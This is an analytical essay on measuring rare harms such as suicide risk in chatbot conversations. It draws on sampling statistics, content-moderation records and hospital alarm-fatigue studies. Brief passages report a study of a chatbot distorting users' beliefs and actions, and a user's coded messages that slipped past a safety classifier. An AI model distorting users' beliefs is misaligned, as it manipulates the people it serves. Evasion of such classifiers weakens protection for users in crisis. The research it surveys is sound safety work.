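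It takes less work to read only the cases that fell just short of a flag. In September 2025 Stamatis and colleagues ran a machine judge four times on each of 10,000 Ash conversations. For a later batch, they sent a conversation to clinicians only if at least three runs had flagged it, because the earlier threshold of one run had produced more work than the clinicians could sustain. To check what the stricter threshold might miss, they reviewed the 318 September conversations that only one or two runs had flagged. They found no case where Ash had failed to offer crisis resources, which puts an upper limit of 0.94% on the rate of such failures among similar conversations.

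That limit applies only to conversations near the threshold. Applying it to all lower-scoring conversations would require assuming that failures become rarer as the score falls, but some dangerous conversations look entirely harmless to software. One Ash user devised a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts and colours for their intensity. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not react, although the chatbot interpreted it correctly and offered crisis resources. To find such cases, reviewers have to sample from the entire unflagged group. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) describes such a check on conversations between programmers. Two annotators checked 5,000 of the 122,883 conversations that an automated validator had not flagged for review, and found 11 labelling errors.

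A company can give each case its own chance of selection instead of forming groups. It sets a higher chance for cases with high risk scores, then weights each selected case by the inverse of its chance, so a case with a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100 cases. The estimate is right on average if every case has a known chance of selection above zero. Pinterest has used this method daily for more than a year. In three policy areas, its samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted only by the number of views.

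Relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score narrowed the interval by 46% compared with using views alone. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the plain score did, because a few rarely chosen items had very large weights.

A narrow interval can also be misleading. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested several sampling methods on 142,404 card payments. Of these, 223 were fraudulent, a prevalence close to that of suicidal planning among ChatGPT users. With 2.5% of the payments labelled, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate 92% of the time under uniform sampling, but only 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the method, when a model's uncertainty guided the choice of payments.

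Wu and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the small number of frauds, made worse by the model's confident mistakes. The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the guided methods could easily miss them. A sample with none of these frauds produces a rate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow, because it contains no evidence of the model's mistakes. A crisis in a chatbot conversation could have the same effect if the software confidently classified it as fiction.

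### Combining machine and human labels

Software can label far more conversations than people can read. *Prediction-powered inference*, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of machine labels:

$$\text{estimate} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i)}_{\text{machine's rate in the large set}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big)}_{\text{machine's excess over humans}}$$

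Here $f$ is the software's verdict on a case and $Y$ is the human reviewer's, each 1 for a positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the software flags 1.13% of 100 million users. In a random sample that people also review, it flags 0.98 percentage points more users than they do. Subtracting that excess from 1.13% gives an estimate of 0.15%.

The method needs human labels from a random sample of the same population, and software that was not trained on those labels. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports simulations in which the software was trained on them without further safeguards. When a tenth of the data had labels, nominal 95% intervals contained the truth only about 58% of the time. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so it does not account for reviewers' mistakes.

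For rare harms, the benefit of adding machine labels depends heavily on the detector, because the width of the interval depends mainly on how often machine and human labels differ. With the weaker detector, they differ for about 1% of users, nearly seven times the number of true cases, so the machine labels add more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting the weight of the machine labels, and is essentially never worse than using human labels alone. Fiedler found that it also handles a poor machine judge better than the Rogan–Gladen correction does.

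The table applies the published formulas to the two detectors from the staffing table. It shows how many users' conversations reviewers must read to estimate a rate of 0.15% to within a tenth, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes and machine labels are unlimited.

| Method | Detector specificity 99% | Detector specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 256,000 | 256,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.7 million | 196,000 |
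| PPI++ | 229,000 | 124,000 |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged users | 43,000 | 31,000 |

With either detector, choosing which users' conversations people review saves far more work than correcting the machine labels afterwards. The last row is somewhat optimistic because it relies on only about five true cases among the unflagged users, too few for the usual formula to be reliable.

### Estimates from real conversations

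OpenAI published its 2025 rates without confidence intervals and did not say whether it had corrected them for its detector's false alarms. With so many users, sampling error could easily be negligible. False alarms are the greater concern, because if the detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless users, those errors would account for a third of the reported 0.15%.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot was distorting users' beliefs, judgements or actions. The software found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. It found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048%, with an interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. That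 interval is about as wide as chance alone would produce in a sample of this size. If the software wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 10,000, the error would be larger than the width of the interval. The software also rated each conversation separately, so it could not detect a belief that developed over several weeks of chats.

OpenAI has used samples to predict how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the next reply and used another model to grade it. After release, they graded real replies in the same way, analysing about 1.3 million conversations in all. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the later rates, but one type of misbehaviour occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 instead of the predicted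 1.7. The researchers attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which a bigger sample would not remove. Because the same model graded both sets of replies, close agreement would not prove that either rate was correct.

Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%. If ChatGPT gives one reply to each of 3 billion messages a day, misbehaviour at that rate would happen 90,000 times a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studies rarer replies with importance sampling, which uses a deliberately unsafe model to produce harmful replies more often and then reweights them. This can reveal how often a chatbot would give a dangerous answer to a particular prompt, but not how many users are in crisis, because researchers can't generate more users as they can replies.

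These samples exclude some people and conversations. Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The Ash audit covered only users who had agreed to share their data for research. People may well be more likely to use Temporary Chats for what they most want to keep private. If so, the true rate of suicidal conversations is higher than the sample suggests, and reading more of the included conversations would not show by how much.

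## What content moderation records show about speed and error

Social networks have for years employed people to review flagged material, so their records can replace some of the guesses in the staffing estimates. The records show how fast moderators work and how often platforms later reverse a decision. But most of those decisions are about short public posts, and some of the figures don't apply to private conversations.

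### Fifteen seconds of reading

For *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) conducted in-depth interviews with 16 moderators in India. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), these moderators routinely received about 1,500 items per 8-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds for each.

TikTok moderators elsewhere have described a similar pace. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) draws on interviews with nine moderators in Colombia, and Gebrekidan's *Unveiling* (2026), funded by a trade union, draws on interviews with 11 current and former workers in London. These are small groups, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk, but their descriptions of the pace match closely.

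| Moderators | Target | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| India, several platforms | 1,500 items per 8-hour shift | 15 to 20 seconds |
| Colombia, TikTok | 900 videos a day | 15 seconds to watch, 28 in total |
| London, TikTok | 172 videos an hour | 21 seconds |

The 28-second figure is one Colombian moderator's seven working hours divided by 900 videos. The London workers usually watched at double speed because they had to see each video to the end.

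An adult typically reads about 240 words a minute, so 15 to 20 seconds is enough to read 60 to 80 words, with no time left to think. That covers most social media posts. If a long chat has 100 exchanges, each with 30 words from the user and 200 from the chatbot, it contains 23,000 words and takes 96 minutes to read. Someone who read without a break for an 8-hour shift would finish five of these chats. Reading only the user's messages would take more than 12 minutes per chat.

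The 10 minutes per case in the staffing estimates would cover about 2,400 words, or the last ten exchanges of that conversation. Moderation records therefore can't justify a shorter handling time for chats. Live video is a closer comparison. One London moderator told Gebrekidan that reviewers had to watch a whole live stream, even if it took several hours.

### What the targets reward

Employers enforce this pace with targets for time and accuracy. In Colombia, the monthly bonus was up to a quarter of a moderator's salary and depended on output, punctuality and accuracy. One moderator who got through 700 videos in a shift instead of 900 received a disciplinary notice, which ruled out a bonus for that month. In London, workers who scored below 90% for accuracy three times in a row could be put on a performance plan, which one worker described as a way of letting people go.

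Moderators in India saved time by picking items they could judge quickly and leaving the complicated ones waiting. On some platforms, they were also more likely to remove a post than to de-rank it, which means leaving it online but showing it to fewer people, because removing a post took two steps and de-ranking it took four. One moderator quoted in NRI Affairs' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* says they "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time".

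Dismissing a flagged chat is probably the quickest decision a reviewer can make. At OpenAI, staff who investigate a case further have to rate its risk against structured criteria, while a dismissal presumably takes a click or two. A strict time target would then lead reviewers to dismiss too many cases, and nobody would notice unless a second person reread the dismissed ones.

A reviewer can meet an accuracy target and still miss most true cases, because most flags are false alarms. With the weaker detector in the staffing table, only 12% of flagged users are true cases, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 88% of the time. One who missed four out of five people in danger but correctly dismissed every false alarm would score just over 90%, enough to stay off a performance plan in London.

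In *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) make the same objection to European law, which requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. The share of correct decisions is a poor measure when violations are rare, so they argue that the law should be read as requiring precision and recall.

The score also depends on who decides the right answer. At TikTok in London, quality analysts settled cases where moderators disagreed. That can correct one moderator's mistake, but it won't catch a threat that two tired moderators both miss, because they don't disagree.

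### What a 97.6% success rate leaves out

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025. According to Social Media Today, automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review, and TikTok said that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct".

This second figure measures precision. It covers only content the software acted on, so it would be the same whether the software had missed a thousand violations or a billion. It also contains no information about people's decisions.

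"Confirmed" may also mean less than it sounds. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report October to December 2023* defined accuracy as the proportion of videos and ads for which the original decision was "upheld or maintained". Its *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* named the outcomes of user appeals as the relevant evidence. If a removal counts as correct whenever nobody overturns it, then every removal that a user doesn't appeal raises the accuracy rate, even if the removal was wrong.

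The figures for late 2025 fit that reading. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the platforms' official reports, which show that TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of about 15.4 million complaints, or 7.1 million times. Those reversals equal 2.8% of the 259 million actions that TikTok reported taking on its own initiative under its terms, and the remaining 97.2% is close to the published 97.6%. This doesn't prove that TikTok still uses the 2023 definition, but it shows how a company can reverse nearly half of the decisions that users challenge and still report accuracy of about 97%.

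Some platforms also publish recall, another name for sensitivity. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight platforms reported to the EU for the same half-year. Four of them show how little the measures have to do with one another:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
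| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's figures, taken literally, mean that its automated systems were 100% accurate after rounding, yet missed almost half of all violations. Both can be true if violations are rare enough. YouTube's recall is so low that the figure may measure something else.

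TikTok's recall figure is identical to the share of violating content that its software handled without human review. If TikTok reused that number, it measures how much of the known violating content the software handled and excludes violations that nobody found. Trujillo and colleagues advise caution with all these data, partly because platforms report different totals in different places. For example, TikTok reported 169 million own-initiative actions to the EU's public database, 90 million fewer than in its own report.

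### Why appeals are a poor sample

Over two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The 30% figure can't be taken as the error rate for all moderation decisions, because people who believe they have broken no rule have more reason to appeal than people who know they have.

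Appeals alone can't establish what share of TikTok's decisions are wrong. It could be as low as 2.8% if every wronged user complained and TikTok judged each complaint correctly, or near 46% if users were equally likely to complain whether or not the decision was wrong.

Reversal rates also vary widely between services. For late 2025, Maynard gives 9.6% for YouTube and 93.5% for the online shop SHEIN. A low rate may mean that the first decisions were careful, but it may equally mean that reviewers were reluctant to reverse them or that many complaints were baseless.

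Appeals are more useful as a warning that something has changed than as a measure of error. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that Meta had begun to remove more harmless material. Davy stresses that some people and groups are more likely to appeal than others, so we can't tell even from this pattern how many removals were wrong.

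Outside bodies offer a more independent check. Appeals Centre Europe lets users dispute platform decisions for free, including refusals to remove content they reported. Its *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre reviewed 1,433 refusals to remove reported hate speech and disagreed with 1,006 (70%). Across all subjects, it disagreed with 59% of the decisions it could review. It reviewed only 18 removals under suicide and self-harm rules and disagreed with 10.

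These disputes are even less typical than ordinary appeals. Three campaign groups that focus on hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content that platforms had left online, so they probably supplied most of the hate speech sample. Such groups look for clear violations, so the 70% isn't the error rate for all reported posts, but it is good evidence that platforms leave up many posts that break their own rules.

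In 72% of the centre's decisions, the platform sent no content and the centre found for the user by default. This may explain why out-of-court bodies decided 85.5% of disputes against the platforms in Maynard's figures, a much higher share than the centre reaches when it reads the material.

A chatbot company would learn even less from appeals. Users who lose their accounts can complain, but they don't know when a reviewer has read their cry for help and dismissed it. Campaign groups can't report the conversation either.

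### Searching for what moderators missed

Counting missed cases requires reading material that the platform left alone. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) did this for Twitter in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They drew representative samples totalling 540,000 tweets from all 375 million public tweets of one day in September 2022, before the company changed owners. Three trained native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's rules. About 0.29% were hateful.

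Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Their authors may have deleted some of the others, since Twitter had suspended only 8.4% of the users who posted hate speech. Tweets with violent hate were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, but violent ones were so rare that the study could have detected only a large difference. By contrast, the removal rate for scams was 29 percentage points higher than for neutral tweets after statistical adjustment.

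Tonneau and colleagues then tested whether better results were possible. None of the classifiers they tried could separate hateful tweets from merely offensive ones without many errors, but the best ones put about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. In a simulation using the staff numbers Twitter had reported, moderators who read the highest-ranked tweets first would have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. Preventing 80% of the exposure to English-language hate would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, so the researchers blame how the company allocated resources more than the technology.

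That optimism is harder to justify for chatbots. The simulated moderators also gave priority to tweets that were already getting attention, so a few decisions about popular posts could protect many readers. A private conversation has only one reader, so reviewers who miss it can't make up for that by catching a more popular one. They would have to rely entirely on the ranking, and to reach half of the people in danger, they would have to read the top 3.2% of cases, which for a billion users is 32 million a week. Newer models may well rank conversations better than these classifiers ranked tweets.

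The annotators agreed only moderately about where hate speech begins, though they agreed more often about extreme cases. OpenAI's mental health specialists also disagreed on about a quarter of difficult replies. If careful reviewers often disagree, meeting a 95% accuracy target depends partly on how well a moderator can guess the supervisor's opinion.

### Fewer moderators, harder cases

TikTok reduced its EU moderation staff by 41%, from 6,354 in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*) to 3,738 in the first half of 2026 (Social Media Today), although it had added 64 moderators since the previous report. By then, its EU audience had grown to 189 million, and software made 94.1% of removals without human review.

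EU law doesn't prevent such cuts. It requires platforms to enforce their rules diligently but sets no specific level of resources for moderation (Virkkunen, 2025, *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*).

It is hard to tell whether the cuts made moderation worse. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. The figure for automated decisions in the second half was 97.6%, so the apparent error rate tripled. But the two reports probably count different things, because removals also jumped from 27.8 million to 112 million just as the EU introduced standard reporting rules.

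The London workers did notice a decline. One told Gebrekidan that harmful material was getting past the software unchecked. TikTok had also cut night shifts and stopped sending the most graphic videos to a separate group of moderators first, so the London team saw more of them. In August 2025 the company announced plans that put up to 500 London jobs at risk, and more than 400 people had lost theirs by November. These workers were fighting for their jobs and for union recognition, which gave them a motive to doubt the software, but they also saw what it let through.

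Automation reduces the number of cases people review by more than it reduces their work. According to HIIG, a German institute for internet research, the cases left for people are often the most complex and distressing. For example, if a queue held 80 easy cases that took one minute each and 20 hard ones that took 20 minutes each, software that handled all the easy cases would remove 80% of the queue but only 17% of the work. The average time reviewers spent on each case would rise from 4.8 minutes to 20.

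Even after the cuts, TikTok has about one moderator for every 51,000 users in the EU. At the same ratio, a chatbot with 1 billion users would have nearly 20,000 reviewers. At 10 minutes per case, they could read about 3.6 million cases a week. That is enough to cover every case flagged by the better detector in the staffing table, but less than a third of those flagged by the weaker one. A workforce of that size would be normal for a large platform, but OpenAI has described its own teams as "small".

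### How the work wears people down

Reading about violence and suicide affects how well moderators work as well as how they feel. Moderators in Colombia described depression, anxiety, tremors and lost sleep. One had a phobia of videos of people eating live animals, so she covered her screen for ten seconds, and no one reviewed that part of the video. She asked for psychological support and heard nothing for two months.

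Several London workers described growing numb. One said that when he saw something disturbing, he would compare it with a worse video and decide it wasn't so bad. A reviewer who judges a suicidal message that way may give it too low a priority, and would be slow to notice that his standards had changed. The company offered wellness sessions, but these didn't count as productive time, so workers who attended risked a lower score.

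Interviews like these can't establish how common such harm is, or how much of it the work caused. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) measured exposure among 19 American moderators, who spent an average of 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images. About nine in ten had to review physical or sexual abuse of children. Most earned at least $90,000 a year, far more than the moderators in India or Colombia, so well-paid moderators can also have heavy exposure.

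Moderators' unions want employers to limit that exposure. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* calls for strict time limits on harmful content and an end to productivity targets for the worst of it. If a chatbot company capped distressing reading at 4 hours a day, or 20 hours a week, it would need 50% more reviewers than the staffing estimates assume.

Turnover also reduces capacity, by an amount that depends mostly on training. If the staff of 616 that keeps 110 reviewers on duty around the clock stay for two years on average, the company has to replace 308 of them a year. One London moderator had two weeks of training, mostly about policy, before starting work. If every new reviewer had the same, their training would take up the equivalent of about 12 full-time jobs. But learning to tell a suicidal person from a tired one who is joking surely takes longer than learning a list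 of banned content. Three months of supervised practice would take up the equivalent of 77 full-time jobs, an eighth of the staff, not counting the time of the experienced reviewers who teach.

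## What hospital alarms show about alert fatigue

Most of the flags that chat reviewers open may be false, a problem that a slower pace and longer training would not solve. Hospital staff have worked with similarly unreliable warnings for decades. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level crosses a limit, and prescribing software warns doctors about risky doses and drug combinations. This has let researchers in hospitals study *alert fatigue*, in which people respond less to alerts after getting many that needed no action.

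### An alarm every eight minutes

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a death that drew press attention to alarm fatigue in 2010. A monitor at an American hospital sounded several low heart rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them.

For their own study, the researchers recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced about 2.6 million alarms. The hospital had set most of them to appear only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

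Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even brushing one's teeth can produce a signal that looks like a dangerous rhythm. A single patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the monitor's leads, accounted for 45% of the alarms. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false.

Many true alarms also need no action. The monitors sounded 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, and 502 were true. An implanted device in one patient quickly ended 334 of these episodes. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted 30 seconds, the point after which guidelines support drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Staff therefore had to find one emergency among about every 320 alarms for this rhythm. Drew and colleagues did not measure how quickly anyone responded.

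### Filming the nurses

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) reports on 210 hours of video of 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital. The researchers timed how long a nurse took to reach or look into the room after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician there. About 13% of alarms for clinical conditions in intensive care were actionable, meaning they led to an intervention or consultation or should have. On the general ward, 1% were actionable.

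Nurses were slower when the same patient's monitor had recently produced many non-actionable alarms. These are the response times from the study's statistical model:

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The raw response times for the ward show a less clear pattern. After 80 or more such alarms, nurses answered half of the new ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But the slowest quarter of responses took at least 58 minutes, compared with at least 18 after fewer than 30 alarms. The typical response time can therefore look normal even when some patients wait about an hour or longer.

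The study shows an association but can't establish the cause. It was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were, and the researchers had sought out patients with many alarms.

Bonafide's team later filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on one unit and did adjust for several such factors. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer made a difference. Other circumstances did:

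| Circumstance | Response time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes with more than two |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes with more |
| Patient had an earlier alarm that needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes without one |

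The larger study deserves more weight, so the apparent effect of false alarms in the first may have come partly from workload or from differences between patients. The larger study is still observational, though, and factors it did not measure could explain some of these gaps.

Evidence from adults is also mixed. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff at three Swedish hospitals took a median of 11 seconds to confirm severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of about 21 seconds for the less severe alarms and less than one second for the severe ones. The researchers analysed 396,011 alarms but could not tell which were false.

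### When reminders multiply

Doctors also get alerts on their computers. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York. The software showed them about 1.3 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine or a cancer screening, usually when they opened a patient's record. The typical clinician accepted 19% of them.

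Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. By this pattern, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at two per visit would be expected to accept 14% at three and about 10% at four. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

These figures compare different clinicians, so they do not show that giving a clinician fewer reminders would lead that clinician to accept more of the remaining ones. Clinicians who received many reminders may have had patients with more complicated illnesses, although the analysis adjusted for the number of illnesses. The study also covered about 326,000 warnings about drug allergies and interactions, but the typical clinician accepted almost none of them, so acceptance had little room to fall further.

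### Why a high override rate can be reasonable

A doctor who dismisses a drug warning and prescribes anyway *overrides* it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. More recent figures are near the top of this range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors in a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings in 2020. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) reports an override rate of 88% for 38,409 warnings at a large teaching hospital, all about interactions that the software classed as very severe.

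When pharmacists at the second hospital reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of them, which suggests the doctors were less reckless than they may seem. Almost half of the warnings concerned prescriptions that combined two types of blood thinner, and the software often lacked facts about the patient that the doctor had. A doctor may also know that the patient has taken the same combination safely before, or may plan to monitor the patient closely.

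Other overrides are mistakes. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode drug interaction warnings most often at practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Reviewers judged 68% of these overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or heart damage. Clinicians at these practices overrode 60% of all interaction warnings. If the same share of those overrides was inappropriate, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 19% of all warnings.

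In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. For drug interactions alone, it ranged from 0% to 95%. An override rate therefore can't be read as an error rate, and someone has to examine the individual decisions. Likewise, if a chat reviewer dismisses nine flags out of ten, someone has to check those dismissals to learn how many were wrong.

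### Numb, overloaded or sensible

Researchers disagree about why people stop responding, and the remedy depends on the answer. They may become *desensitised*, so that a familiar alert no longer catches their attention. They may be *overloaded*, with too many alerts and too much other work to examine each one. Or they may have learned that the alert is usually wrong and sensibly give it a low priority. Each explanation makes a different prediction:

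| Explanation | Expected pattern | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Desensitisation | Response falls the longer an alert is in use, even if its reliability and the workload stay the same | Change how the alert looks or sounds |
| Overload | Response falls as alerts and other tasks pile up, and recovers when they ease | Send fewer alerts or add staff |
| Sensible neglect | Response follows the share of alerts that are true, and stays fast for the kinds that usually matter | Make the alerts more accurate |

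Ancker and colleagues tested the first prediction on six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder. More patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere later in the season, which could explain the fall. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, and the paper cites an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

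Acceptance dropped with each extra reminder, and nurses with a single patient responded faster. Both findings fit overload. Clinicians who saw more patients in a year accepted reminders about as often as those who saw fewer, but this is weak evidence against overload because an annual total doesn't show how rushed a clinician was during any one visit.

Sensible neglect best explains why nurses answered alarms for lethal rhythms so quickly. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses in the larger filmed study reached patients with actionable alarms in less than a minute on average. The hospital infers that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms mattered. That average is uncertain because there were only 50 actionable alarms, and nurses who recognise most emergencies could still occasionally make a disastrous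 mistake.

Some findings fit more than one explanation. New nurses responded about twice as fast as experienced ones, perhaps because experience dulls attention, or perhaps because it teaches nurses which alarms they can safely ignore. A trial could separate these explanations by varying the number of alarms and their reliability independently, but none of these hospital studies did. If a trial added true alarms and kept the number of false ones the same, overloaded staff should respond more slowly, while staff who had been sensibly ignoring unreliable alarms should respond faster.

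### Probability matching

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The others answered all of the alarms or none. Because the experimenters set the reliability themselves, this is better evidence than the hospital studies that unreliable alarms cause people to respond less often, though the students weren't responsible for patients.

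Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms usually gives worse results than a fixed rule. Suppose 25% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. Someone who answers a random quarter of all alarms makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. In *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, Ellerby and Tunney describe a human tendency to spread choices across options even when this reduces the total reward.

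Of course, ignoring every alarm would be a terrible policy in a hospital, where a missed emergency is far worse than a wasted walk. Let $p$ be the share of alarms that are true, $c$ the cost of checking one and $L$ the harm from missing a true one. Checking is worthwhile when the harm it prevents on average exceeds its cost:

$$p \times L > c$$

If the alarms all look alike, staff should therefore check all of them or none, depending on whether the expected harm of ignoring an alarm outweighs the time needed to check it. At the 12% precision of the weaker detector in the staffing table, reading every flag is worthwhile if missing a true case is more than about eight times as bad as spending the time to read one flag. Few people would doubt that missing a true case of suicide risk is that bad.

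A reviewer who matched probabilities would instead read 12% of the flags carefully and dismiss the rest. Choosing at random, the reviewer would miss 88% of the true cases the software had caught, or almost 1.2 million of the 1.35 million people a week in the staffing example. Real reviewers would do better if a quick glance helped them choose which flags to read.

### Turning the alarms down

Hospitals can cut the number of alarms dramatically. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) covers eight studies of remedies, including these:

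| Change | Design | Effect on alarms | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen alarm limit of 85% instead of 90% | Randomised trial, recovery room | 61% fewer | True low oxygen for over a minute: 6% instead of 2% |
| Disposable monitor wires | Cluster-randomised trial, cardiac unit | 29% fewer signal-failure alarms | No harm reported |
| Wider limits and new alarm priorities | Before and after, cardiac unit | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
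| Wider limits, delays, daily electrode changes and earlier end of monitoring | Over time, children's ward | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed sudden deterioration |

The randomised trial of the oxygen limit gives the clearest warning. A lower limit removed most of the alarms, but three times as many patients had a prolonged lack of oxygen. The two studies without randomisation report larger cuts in alarms and no harm, but serious events are rare, so a single unit could easily miss a small increase. Only five of the eight studies measured safety.

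A short delay gives a brief problem time to pass before the alarm sounds. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (2021) found that 67% of the lower-priority oxygen alarms stopped without anyone silencing them. In a reanalysis of the oxygen trial, a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms as the lower limit did, but staff would have learned later about sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

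Hospitals can also sort alerts into tiers. The San Francisco units already did this, and only 15% of their alarms made a sound, but that still came to 187 audible alarms per bed per day. For drug warnings, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) concludes that only single-site studies have shown tiers to be feasible. Removing useless warnings helps a little. After one children's hospital removed irrelevant interaction alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, according to a study that Ancker and colleagues cite. The pharmacists evidently still thought most of the remaining warnings were not worth following.

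Machine learning may be able to remove false alarms more selectively. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) tested a filter on recorded alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 71% of which were false. The filter can keep an alarm, suppress it or defer the decision. It suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones. Out of 1,000 alarms with the same mix, it would suppress about 531 false alarms and 4 genuine ones. Genuine alarms would then make up about 61% of those remaining, up from 29% of the original 1,000.

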